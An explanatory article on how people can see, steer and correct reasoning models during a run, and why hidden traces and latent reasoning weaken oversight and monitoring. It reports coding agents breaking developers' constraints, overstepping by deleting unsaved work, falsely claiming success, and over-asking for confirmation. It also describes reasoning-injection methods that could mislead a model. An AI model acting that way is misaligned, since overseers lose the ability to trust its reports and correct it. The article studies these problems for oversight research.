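# Losing the ability to steer an AI model while it reasons, and what this costs human oversight

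## What it means to steer a model while it reasons

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce intermediate reasoning before its final answer. It may work for a few seconds on an easy question and for minutes or hours on a hard one. Mid-reasoning steering means giving the model new information or instructions after it has started reasoning and before it has finished. People want to interrupt a model, as they would a colleague, when its work is going wrong and waiting for it to finish would waste time or do damage. How well they can steer it depends partly on how much of the work so far they can see, and AI companies show most people very little of it.

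### From request to answer

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks a reasoning model to draft next year's budget. She gives it access to the accounts, the lease, the shared planning spreadsheet and the office email. The lease sets the rent at £4,800 a quarter. Two minutes in, the model misreads this as £4,800 a month and calculates the year's rent as £57,600 instead of £19,200. Everything it does in the next eighteen minutes relies on that £38,400 error.

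A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the next token from the text so far, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model can use most of its tokens to work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this reasoning takes anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request. A sample response in the guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning.

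The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad. A model can get only so far into a problem in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. In the budget run, an early note might contain "rent: £4,800 a month", and every later total builds on it.

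Between stretches of reasoning, the model makes tool calls, which are requests to other software to open a file, run a calculation or send a message. It reasons about the results before continuing. The model uses these calls to act outside its own reasoning. Suppose that in minute nine it concludes that the budget is in deficit. In minute fourteen it deletes a part-time post from the shared spreadsheet and saves the file. In minute sixteen it emails the team leader to ask about handover dates. In minute twenty it gives its final answer, a tidy budget with a paragraph that describes the cut as regrettable.

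Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a model keeps in its internal numbers instead of writing as text. Every model does some of it, since producing even one token takes many layers of arithmetic. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, limits how far this can go. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer can travel from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token, so a long enough series of steps has to appear in the chain of thought. They do not conclude that the text is complete, and they expect that other designs could change how much reasoning stays latent. Recurrent depth, for example, runs the same layers several times before each token, which leaves room for more latent reasoning. A model can probably misread one word in a lease without writing down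 any step, in which case the chain of thought would contain only the result.

### Who is watching, and what reaches them

Someone trying to catch the treasurer's error could look in four places. The raw trace, which is the chain of thought as the model wrote it, contains the wrong rent from minute two. The reasoning summary, a shortened account that the provider shows in place of the raw trace, may or may not mention rent. The record of actions shows a post disappearing from a spreadsheet but not why. The final output lists rent as £57,600, which the treasurer will recognise as wrong if she remembers the lease.

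The user, who made the request, usually sees the least before the model finishes. OpenAI tells users in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* that the model may show a short preamble before it starts reasoning, and that they can add instructions while it is thinking. So she could have typed a correction in minute three, but she would have needed a reason to. In products that other firms build on a model, those firms largely decide what she sees.

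Those firms are the developers, and they have a limited view of the reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Thinking* that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can receive either a summary or an empty reasoning field, and the company's newest models return the empty field by default. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still returned its full reasoning when Anthropic wrote *Extended thinking*. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies summaries only on request. Developers can get the reasoning tokens from OpenAI in encrypted form, so that their software can send them back with the next request. Both companies charge developers for all of the reasoning. The charity's software supplier might learn that the budget run used thirty thousand reasoning tokens but be unable to read any of them. The supplier has a better view of the model's actions, because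 its own software carries out many of the tool calls.

The provider keeps the raw trace. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company monitors the full record of its internal runs, including chains of thought, and had extended a similar system to all customer runs in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the system as software that reviews reasoning and actions alongside the run and can stop some conversations. A developer whose project triggers an alert may get only a description of the category of concern, or no description at all. OpenAI also found that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour from what they can see, was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

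OpenAI built its monitor for consequential cases such as transfers of sensitive data and destructive changes. It would probably miss a misread lease, because nothing in the raw trace looks like misconduct and the software has nothing to check the rent against. The treasurer knows the rent but cannot see the trace. It is easy to overlook that the people who know the task are not the ones who can read the reasoning, because each group does have some oversight.

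Regulators have a less direct view of a model's reasoning. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice report their safety measures and processes to the EU's AI Office, under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute. These reports cover how a company manages risk and would not normally describe individual runs. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to request information and access to models began on 2 August 2026. Outside evaluators can sometimes see more. The code lists chains of thought among the kinds of access they may need, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave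 METR, an independent evaluation group, access to raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models. This was a pilot exercise and did not give METR the power to redirect a customer's run.

### Four abilities under one word

"Steering" a model while it reasons covers four separate activities: seeing the current state of the work, predicting the next step, changing the course, and undoing what the model has already done.

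Seeing the state means knowing, in minute nine, that the model is working with a rent of £57,600. A list of its actions would not reveal this. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a real case of the same problem, a recorded session in which a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Anyone watching the actions could see that the attempt failed. Later the agent reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the source code containing it. To catch this second error, a supervisor had to compare the agent's claim with the code.

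To predict what a model will do, a supervisor needs to know more than what it has found. A treasurer who knows that the model has found a deficit still does not know whether it will cut a post, draw on reserves or stop and ask her. Some of Anthropic's recent models can write a short progress update before a tool call that describes both what they have just found and what they are about to do. Developers have to turn on the display of these updates. Anthropic also warns that the models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which are the runs where a supervisor would most want them.

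Some products have made it easier to redirect a model. With OpenAI's GPT-6 models, a developer's software can pass on a user's correction while a response is still running. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* specifies that an "accepted" message has been queued, but the model may not have acted on it yet. Steering also doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. When OpenAI's monitor stops a conversation, that doesn't undo earlier actions either.

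Undoing what the model did therefore depends mostly on things outside the model. If the spreadsheet keeps old versions, the treasurer can restore the part-time post in a minute, but the team leader has already read the email.

A person can have any one of these abilities without the others. The treasurer can change the model's course without seeing its reasoning, by typing "check the rent" on a hunch. An evaluator who reads a trace the next day can see the reasoning but can't change it. Engineers noticed this separation long before language models. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the older automation literature: "automation of control and automation of monitoring are quite independent of one another". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) ties effective oversight to situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what the process is doing, what that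 means and what will happen next), predictability, time to intervene and a manageable workload. A new button for sending corrections provides none of these by itself, so it isn't evidence that oversight as a whole has improved.

### Why operators of plants, ships and grids are a useful comparison

An operator is a person who supervises an automated process and may intervene in it. Operators of chemical plants, ships and power grids mostly cannot see the process directly, so they read instruments to work out what is happening and act through controls whose effects may take time to appear. The treasurer is in much the same position but has poorer instruments.

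The engineer Thomas Sheridan named this arrangement supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies his framework to programmers who supervise coding agents. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the system by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. After intervening, the supervisor returns to teaching within the same job, then uses what they learned to plan the next one. A supervisor who can't see intermediate states can only monitor by checking the result, and their first chance to intervene may come after the work is over.

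Research on operators of automated systems has also long documented what goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the "irony of automation" from that research to AI agents: the more capable the automated system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. The findings may not fully transfer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that Sheridan's framework suits physical systems with a clear ground truth and translates only imperfectly to AI agents.

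One reason is that a model interprets instructions. When an operator signals a valve to close by ten per cent, it either does so or sticks, and a sensor can show which. If the treasurer types "the rent is quarterly", the model has to work out that the deficit has vanished, that the post should go back into the spreadsheet and that the team leader needs a second email. It might do all of this from four words, or it might fix the rent line and leave the post cut. OpenAI states in *Using GPT-6* that Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. That helps, but the model still has to judge which gaps are routine.

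A chain of thought also differs from a pressure gauge on a boiler because it is part of the process it reports on, since the model works from what it has written. On hard tasks, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text, which makes the raw trace better evidence than a gauge. On easy tasks the text may matter little, and researchers test for this by altering a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. The trace's role in the computation also makes it easy to distort. Korbak and colleagues warn that if companies showed chains of thought to users, they might come under pressure to train the chains to look safe, and the text could then reflect the model's actual reasoning less accurately.

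Editing a reasoning summary would not steer the model. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. If the treasurer found the wrong rent in a summary and corrected it on her screen, the budget would not change.

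## How correction during a run works, and whether models follow it

A correction can change a reasoning model's answer only if it enters the text the model works from. Software has to stop the model or wait for it to pause, add the correction, and then resume the run. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a way to do this in March 2026 and later offered developers a similar one. Adding a correction is easier than getting the model to follow it. In experiments, some models have used corrections well, while others have ignored them or continued answering the original question. The result depends on the model, the task and how late the correction comes.

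### Stopping, inserting and continuing

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, describe the basic procedure in a short notation. Normally a model *M* takes a question *q* and produces a reasoning trace *r* and an answer *a*:

$$M(q) \mapsto (r, a)$$

To interrupt the model, they let it generate the trace only up to a cut point *X*, which is a fraction of the trace's full length. Then they add some text *i* and run the model again on everything so far:

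$$(1)\quad M(q) \mapsto r_{:X} \qquad\qquad (2)\quad M(q,\, r_{:X},\, i) \mapsto (r'_{X:},\, a')$$

Here $r_{:X}$ is the partial trace, $r'_{X:}$ is the reasoning that follows the insertion, and *a′* is the new answer. An update, *u*, is inserted text that carries new information. It is necessary if the right answer to *q* alone differs from the right answer to *q* and *u* together. The evaluation measures how often *a′* is correct for each cut point and each kind of insertion.

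In the budget run, *q* is the treasurer's request, $r_{:X}$ is the first three minutes of reasoning, and *u* is "the rent is quarterly". The model gets all three in stage 2, and its earlier note that the rent is £4,800 a month is still there. It has to choose between the two statements and then redo every total that depends on the wrong one, and there are more totals the later the correction arrives.

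Engineers can insert a correction in one of two places. They can write it into the open chain of thought, so that the model continues as if the words were its own. Or they can close the reasoning, add the correction as a new user message, and let the model start reasoning again. Wu and colleagues got slightly better results from writing into the chain of thought, at least when they added a few words vouching for the correction, even though a user message makes it clear who is speaking. This was partly because Qwen3, one of the models they tested, supports only one block of reasoning per answer and often failed to open and close a second one properly. That limitation comes from current training and could easily change.

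Writing into the chain of thought requires access to the raw trace, so people outside the AI companies mostly do it with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### What the products do with a correction

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, ChatGPT began to open its response to long, complex requests with an outline of how the model would tackle them. Users could add instructions or change the direction while it worked. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already gave such outlines. From an outline, the treasurer might have learned that the model planned to look for savings, and told it to leave staff alone. She couldn't have learned that it had the rent wrong, because it would have written the outline before it opened the lease. (Whether reviewing plans helps people catch errors is a separate question.)

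Developers got mid-turn steering later, and OpenAI offers it only with the GPT-6 models. Suppose the charity's software uses one of these models and the treasurer types her correction in minute three. The software sends the correction over an open connection, with the ID of the response in progress. OpenAI's server queues the message, then finishes the current output item (the unit of output the model is producing) and any tool work already running on OpenAI's side. It then ends the original response early, marks it as steered, and starts a new response that contains the update. If the original response finishes before the server can interrupt it, the server still starts a new response for the update. In both cases, earlier output and actions are not undone.

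The server sets *X* to a point between items. OpenAI's interface returns reasoning as a separate item, so a correction sent during a long stretch of reasoning may have to wait until that stretch ends.

Tools that run on the charity's side add another delay. Suppose the correction arrives just after the model has asked the charity's software to email the team leader. OpenAI holds the correction until the software reports back, then places it ahead of that report in the model's input. By the time the model reads about the quarterly rent, the email may already have been sent. A developer could make the software check for waiting corrections before it carries out a tool call.

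A correction can also get lost if the connection drops, because the queue exists only as long as the connection does. OpenAI warns developers not to assume that a waiting message survived a disconnection. The software has to keep its own copy and work out whether to send it again. Otherwise, the treasurer may see that her message was accepted and not know that the model never received it.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has a similar option that is off by default. According to Gemini CLI's *Model steering (experimental)*, anything the user types while the agent is working becomes a hint, which the agent receives at the start of its next turn. The software adds an instruction to re-evaluate the plan, classify the hint (as a new task or extra context, for example) and make minimal changes to the affected tasks. This approach suits correcting a file path better than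 correcting the rent in a budget, because the wrong rent may have affected the whole budget.

The user also gets an immediate one-sentence acknowledgement, but a small, fast model writes it before the model doing the work has read the hint. Like OpenAI's notice that a message has been queued, the acknowledgement shows at most that the hint was delivered.

Other coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, also let people interrupt a long run and refine the request without losing the work so far (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, *STEERSEARCH*, 2026). How much this helps depends on what the model does with the new message.

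### When the correction changes the question

To test whether models use an update, Wu and colleagues needed problems that a model would get wrong without it. They took existing maths and programming problems, altered some of the details, and wrote updates that changed the details back. In one problem, a triangle had two sides of ten units until the update made them eight. To check that the models weren't answering from memory of the published problems, the researchers also gave the models the altered versions without updates, and the models almost never gave the original answers.

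The main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They have roughly 8 to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The problems covered school arithmetic (GSM8K), a broader range of maths (MATH-500), competition maths (AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The researchers cut the reasoning traces at five points between 10% and 90% of their length.

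Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the update came late. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% point to what they call self-doubt, where the model expresses doubt about the update and continues its original reasoning despite instructions to expect updates. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and was rare in GPT-OSS. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify these cases, and its labels matched their own on 88% of a sample of 50.

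Wu and colleagues found two more failures when they limited the model's time without changing the problem. A model forced to stop reasoning often carried on inside its answer, which could become ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in code comments. They call this reasoning leakage. A model that was only asked to hurry sometimes abandoned the problem within a few words and gave a wrong answer, which they call panic. On hard tasks, requests to hurry cut accuracy by up to 30%. In their overview, which covers interruptions 30% of the way through the reasoning, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. In their fuller analysis, it accounted for up to 80% of the lost performance.

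A bigger model didn't necessarily cope better. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers partly remedied self-doubt by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice after the update, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This fully resolved the problem on the school arithmetic and on MATH-500, but it left a considerable gap on the AIME problems, and Qwen3 in particular remained fragile in programming. Different wording worked about as well. The model hadn't verified anything but continued as if it had, so the same method would presumably also work with a false update.

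Thakur and colleagues found another failure, which they call answer-target anchoring, in models that search for information as they reason. In their example, a user first asks which team Louis Dunbar played for. Once the model has found the answer, the Harlem Globetrotters, the user asks how many countries the team has played in. A model may look up the countries and still reply with the name of the team.

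The SteerSearch study tested whether models follow corrections during a run by splitting multi-step questions into smaller ones and sending them to the model one by one while it worked. Only the answer to the last question counted. The study compared SteerSearch with Search-R1, an existing method that trains models to answer a single fixed question. SteerSearch trains models on runs that contain interruptions and deletes any answer that the model completes too early. An optional reward encourages the model to shift its reasoning towards the new question.

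| Model | No search training | Search-R1 | SteerSearch | SteerSearch with extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 11.1% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.7% | 36.6% | 44.6% | 45.1% |

The new training didn't make the models worse at ordinary questions, and it helped in conversations written by people. Its advantage over Search-R1 narrowed as the models got larger, up to 14 billion parameters.

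Interruption explains only part of these low scores, though. When Thakur and colleagues gave the Search-R1 models all the questions at once, Qwen2.5-3B still scored only 16.5%, and Qwen3-4B scored 34.3%, slightly less than with interruptions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out which of several questions to answer, however they arrive. They also found that leaving a completed answer in the text did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning. If that holds more widely, the treasurer's best chance to correct the rent is before the model has written down a deficit.

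Models of three or four billion parameters are much smaller than the ones people use for office work. Researchers rely on small open models largely because they can stop them at a chosen point and write into the reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues could not run their test on closed models, so as a substitute they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's hidden reasoning and asked it to write out its thinking as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was also much less capable in this mode, so the result is weak evidence about how it normally behaves. With mid-turn steering, researchers can now send an update to a GPT-6 model while it works, but they still can't choose exactly where to interrupt it or read the trace around that point.

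Tests in which the message arrives between actions don't have this problem, and they give a better picture of larger models. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes. A message sent 60% of the way through the original run added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, completed about 55% of the tasks with an added requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44%, and the three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Opus was clearly using the messages that corrected a mistake, because most models almost never succeeded on those tasks without the message, while Opus's success rate passed 50% within about fifteen actions of receiving it.

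Opus may have failed some tasks because they were too hard, rather than because it handled the interruption badly. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs with runs that never got the message, not with runs that had the full request from the start, so their results don't separate these two causes. The messages also did little damage in the tests with an added requirement, where each model failed only one to five tasks that it had completed without the message.

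One of their failed runs is similar to the budget problem. The user asked for walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey would start at Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. A model would make the same mistake if it corrected the rent line but left the part-time post deleted.

*RealCLI* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code with a simulated user who withheld some information and released each piece when a set condition was met. Scores were higher in this collaborative setting than in plain execution of the task, by 0.2 percentage points for Opus 5, 1.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 and 8.9 for Kimi K3. These results are encouraging, but they measure the collaboration as a whole, so a model could score well and still mishandle a message that arrives in the middle of its reasoning.

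### Why models can recover from bad reasoning and still resist a correction

In other experiments, reasoning models appear very robust to changes in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase or a correct step from another model, and some were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The rest were misleading: a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. After each change, they let the model continue eight times and counted it as robust if most of the eight answers were correct.

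In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly. The strongest models were still right more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps in a row. The smallest model did worst, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. However, recovering from inserted Wikipedia text more than tripled the length of the reasoning on average, although a few models accounted for much of that increase.

The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After an insertion, they tended to write something like "wait" and check the inserted text against the problem. About 15% of the sentences in a trace normally expressed doubt, but the share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed the hesitant phrases, and the models went on in the same confident style. Accuracy then fell more consistently than after any other change. On logic problems,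 adding "Wait" after the insertion often helped. It raised the share of robust cases by about 20 percentage points when the insertion was unrelated reasoning near the start of the trace.

Models' habit of returning to the original question produces both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from Wu and colleagues, who found that doubt led models astray. Returning to the original question helps a model recover when someone inserts nonsense, but it is the wrong response when someone corrects the question itself. Von Recum and colleagues never changed the question.

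The experiments also differ in difficulty, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models could already solve. The effect of timing differs as well. Disturbances do more harm when they come early, probably because more of the reasoning is still to come, while updates are harder to handle when they come late, probably because the model has more finished work to revise.

Training models to doubt less would therefore not be a good fix. A model that accepts whatever appears in its reasoning would be easy to mislead, for example through text on a web page it has just opened. It needs a way to distinguish words that come from someone entitled to change the task. A proper user message can provide this, which is an argument for OpenAI's interface design, even though Wu and colleagues got slightly better results by writing into the trace.

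Doubt does less damage when the model can check the correction. In the maths problems, the model could check the update only against the statement it replaced. In the budget run, a model that doubts the treasurer can reopen the lease and see that she is right. But if she decides halfway through that no one should lose their job this year, the model has no document to check and has to take her word for it.

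Inserting text into the reasoning can also make models follow instructions they might otherwise neglect. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested this on QwQ-32B and on smaller open models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. The method words a reminder as the model's own thought. If the user asks for an itinerary without commas, for example, the model's reasoning begins with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

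On a test of instruction following, this raised accuracy by between 3.0 and 6.7 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter model's score for ignoring stray instructions in the data it was handling rose from 34.8% to 50.2%. Refusals of unsafe requests rose by up to 40.0%. Some of the gain came from repeating the instruction, since the improvement in instruction following shrank from 6.7 to 1.9 points when compared with a prompt that already contained the reminder. One suggested explanation for the rest is that models pay more attention to their own reasoning than to the prompt. That would also help explain why a wrong rent is hard to correct once the model has written it down.

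The method worked best when the guidance came at the very start of the reasoning, so these results don't show that late corrections work. Later trials on DeepSeek R1 and other open models inserted text partway through. Inserting the same guidance at random points generally worked better than waiting for a telltale phrase and replacing it. Someone who can insert text into a model's reasoning can also push the model towards harmful behaviour.

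### Corrections in everyday coding work

In a November 2026 article in *Fact Brief*, Brinsa argued that coding agents often fail to respond properly when users correct them. The article reported that developers' objections accounted for 91.49% of visibly resolved problems, and agents' self-corrections for 2.99%. Both figures come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They measure how the resolved problems came to be resolved, not how often agents ignored corrections.

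Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. Only 9.33% of them had an outcome that was visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of that small group, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Many corrections in the other 90.67% of episodes may also have worked, since developers have little reason to type a message when a fix succeeds.

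The study didn't count cases where an agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before anyone objected, so the 2.99% figure for self-correction doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors.

The study contains better evidence that agents disregard what people tell them. The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit constraint set by the developer, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. The figure was 49.49% for command-line agents, which tend to get larger tasks with less supervision. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them to stop. Others marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer had required. The study includes only episodes in which someone complained, so these percentages don't measure how often agents obey.

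In 90.50% of episodes, the harm was limited to the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, and only 11 episodes led to damage that was hard to reverse. In several of those, agents exceeded their authority, for instance by deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. Complaints per user message fell over the period, but a growing share of them were about broken constraints and inaccurate reports, possibly because training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards following instructions.

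Developers seldom interrupt coding agents while they work. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of coding sessions in which users interrupted the agent mid-turn in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. Most of the correction in these logs therefore came after the agent had finished a piece of work. This makes the logs much more useful for studying how agents respond to being told they were wrong than for studying mid-reasoning steering.

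They also show why an agent's own report isn't enough. In 22.58% of episodes the agent misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of those, it had also broken a constraint and reported that it had met the developer's condition when evidence in the session showed otherwise. *TellOnce* (2026) uses the term "access-compliance gap" for a related problem, in which an agent has access to a user's earlier correction but doesn't follow it. Its test leaves the correction out of the new request and supplies it in other ways, such as through the agent's memory. The agent passes only if its final response or its files show that it did what the user wanted. The treasurer would similarly have to open the spreadsheet to check that the rent is right and the part-time post is back.

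## How sight of the reasoning and access to it are being lost

The treasurer can correct the rent only if she notices that it is wrong, and she has fewer and fewer chances to notice. AI companies withhold the raw trace, and Anthropic has begun to restrict what developers can change in a conversation that contains reasoning. Newer models also do more of their work without writing it down, and they have become better at shaping what they do write. A company could reverse its restrictions fairly quickly, but the changes in the models are harder to undo, and they also reduce how much of the reasoning the companies themselves can see.

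### Summaries instead of traces

When a provider shows a reasoning summary instead of the raw trace, users and developers can no longer see the current state of the work. They are also much less able to predict the model's next step, because a model often writes down its plans before acting on them. They can still redirect the model, but they have to guess when to do so. The provider keeps the raw trace, so it can still see the work and predict the next step as well as before.

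A summary of a model's reasoning can be accurate and still not help a reader catch a mistake. "Read the lease and calculated annual costs" would be a fair summary of a budgeting task whether the model used the right rent or the wrong one.

Sometimes there is no reasoning summary at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra through the interface that OpenAI gives its users. AISI had intended to monitor its own cyber evaluations by reading the model's reasoning summaries, but on long simulated cybersecurity tasks up to 80% of them were missing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model.

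Withheld traces also limit what outside researchers can learn. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by Guan, Wang and colleagues in December 2025, compared OpenAI's models with those of other companies. It had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their developer interfaces return only summaries, so the only models from other companies were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. The same team released most of its test data and its scoring code in April 2026, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, but outsiders still can't use them to score a chain of thought they can't read.

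Even invited evaluators get only partial access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. It could not read the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

Korbak and colleagues warn that showing reasoning traces to users could push companies to train models to produce traces that look safe. That is a reasonable argument for hiding traces from the public, but a much weaker one for hiding them from AISI or Apollo.

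### Reasoning that developers can return but not change

Companies also have a commercial reason to guard the reasoning. Detailed reasoning is good material for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic says that a check it introduced with Claude Fable 5.1, described in *Preserved thinking*, is meant to protect against distillation.

A developer's software normally sends the whole conversation back to the provider with every request, including the signed reasoning blocks from earlier turns. Anthropic's server uses each block's signature to check whether the current model may read the block. It also checks whether anything before the block has changed, including the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. If anything has changed, that block and all later reasoning blocks become invalid. The server then either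 rejects the request or drops the invalid blocks, whichever the developer has chosen.

Suppose the charity's software had copied the lease into its first message with "per quarter" mistyped as "per month", and the treasurer notices ten minutes into the work. Correcting the typo in that message would invalidate all the reasoning since then under the new check. The software could instead add a message saying that the figure was wrong. This would preserve the reasoning but leave the error in the text, where it may keep influencing the model, as finished answers did in the experiments by Thakur and colleagues. The software could also cut the conversation back to an early point, since nothing before the surviving blocks would have changed, but it would lose all the later work.

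Switching models can also remove reasoning. If the software passes one turn of a Fable 5.1 conversation to Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps to save money, the server drops Fable's reasoning for that turn, silently unless the developer has turned on a notice. The treasurer might then write "go back to your second option" to a model that has no record of the options Fable considered.

Preserved thinking therefore stops developers from changing the model's course by rewriting earlier text. They also can no longer remove one early mistake and keep the reasoning that followed. The loss is fairly small in practice, because developers couldn't read the raw reasoning anyway and corrections added at the end still work. Anthropic also applies the check on earlier text by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and only some of its models have it. Still, the change shows that a measure aimed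 at competitors can limit people who only want to fix a mistake.

### Working without writing

With recurrent depth, a model can do more of its work between one token and the next, where nobody can read it as text. An ordinary transformer passes the numbers that represent each token through a stack of layers once, then picks the next token from the result at the top. That result can get back to the bottom of the stack only through a written token.

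A model with recurrent depth sends the numbers through some of the layers again. A common design has opening layers *P*, a middle block *R* that the model repeats, and closing layers *C*:

$$s_0 = P(x), \qquad s_k = R(s_{k-1},\, s_0)\ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,r, \qquad \text{next token from } C(s_r)$$

Here *x* is the text so far, $s_k$ is the internal state after *k* passes, and *r* is the number of passes. The block receives $s_0$ again on each pass so that the original input doesn't fade. Suppose *P* and *C* have 4 layers each and *R* has 32. With one pass, the model applies 40 layers before producing each token. With four passes it applies 136, but it is no larger because every pass uses the same 32 layers.

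In the budget run, one pass might pick the rent out of the lease, another multiply it by twelve, and another compare the total with the charity's income, though real models don't divide up their work this neatly. A model with a single pass might have had to write "£57,600" before reaching its conclusion, and a monitor could have found that figure. With four passes, the model might start by writing that the charity can't afford the part-time post.

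The model still has to write out at least part of a long enough calculation, because the passes eventually end and it has to produce a token. But each extra pass lets it calculate for longer before writing anything, so it can leave more of the short steps that a supervisor would want to check out of the text.

This hides the state from everyone, including the provider, whose copy of the raw trace no longer contains those steps. It also makes the next step harder to predict. Researchers are developing tools that read a model's internal numbers directly, but using them is different from reading the trace. Users can still send corrections, and the model can read them.

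AISI has measured how well models solve competition maths problems without written reasoning. It finds the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, and expresses that difficulty as the time a strong student would need. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra reached 30.9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's result might be too high if similar problems had appeared in its training data.

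*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reported that by December AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best model it had tested before. Either pair of figures implies a jump of roughly seven to nine times. These are maths tests, so the same ratio may not hold for reading leases, though both models can easily multiply a rent by twelve.

OpenAI doesn't let customers turn off Astra's reasoning altogether, and has no current plans to. Astra usually writes some reasoning in normal use, but the maths results show how much it could leave out.

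### What a monitor can tell from reasoning and from actions

To find out how much oversight depends on the chain of thought, researchers can give one monitor the reasoning and another only the actions, and compare how well they do. Guan and colleagues did this with a simple measure. They multiplied the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of problem runs that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of other runs that it correctly leaves alone:

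$$\text{monitorability} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose that in 20 out of 100 budget runs the model made up a figure it couldn't find. A monitor that reads the chains of thought flags 18 of those 20 and clears 76 of the other 80, so its score is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that sees only the actions flags 9 of the 20 and clears the same 76, so its score is 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43. A monitor that tosses a coin would score 0.25, and one that flags every run would score zero.

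Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 80 of the 100 runs but score zero on this measure. The two rates also don't depend directly on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use them to compare a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one.

It is harder to establish the truth about each run, especially why a model gave its answer. Guan and colleagues partly handled this by running the same question with and without a hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points. Nobody can tell which individual answers it influenced, but a good monitor should detect its influence in at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the runs where the model had the hint and picked that answer.

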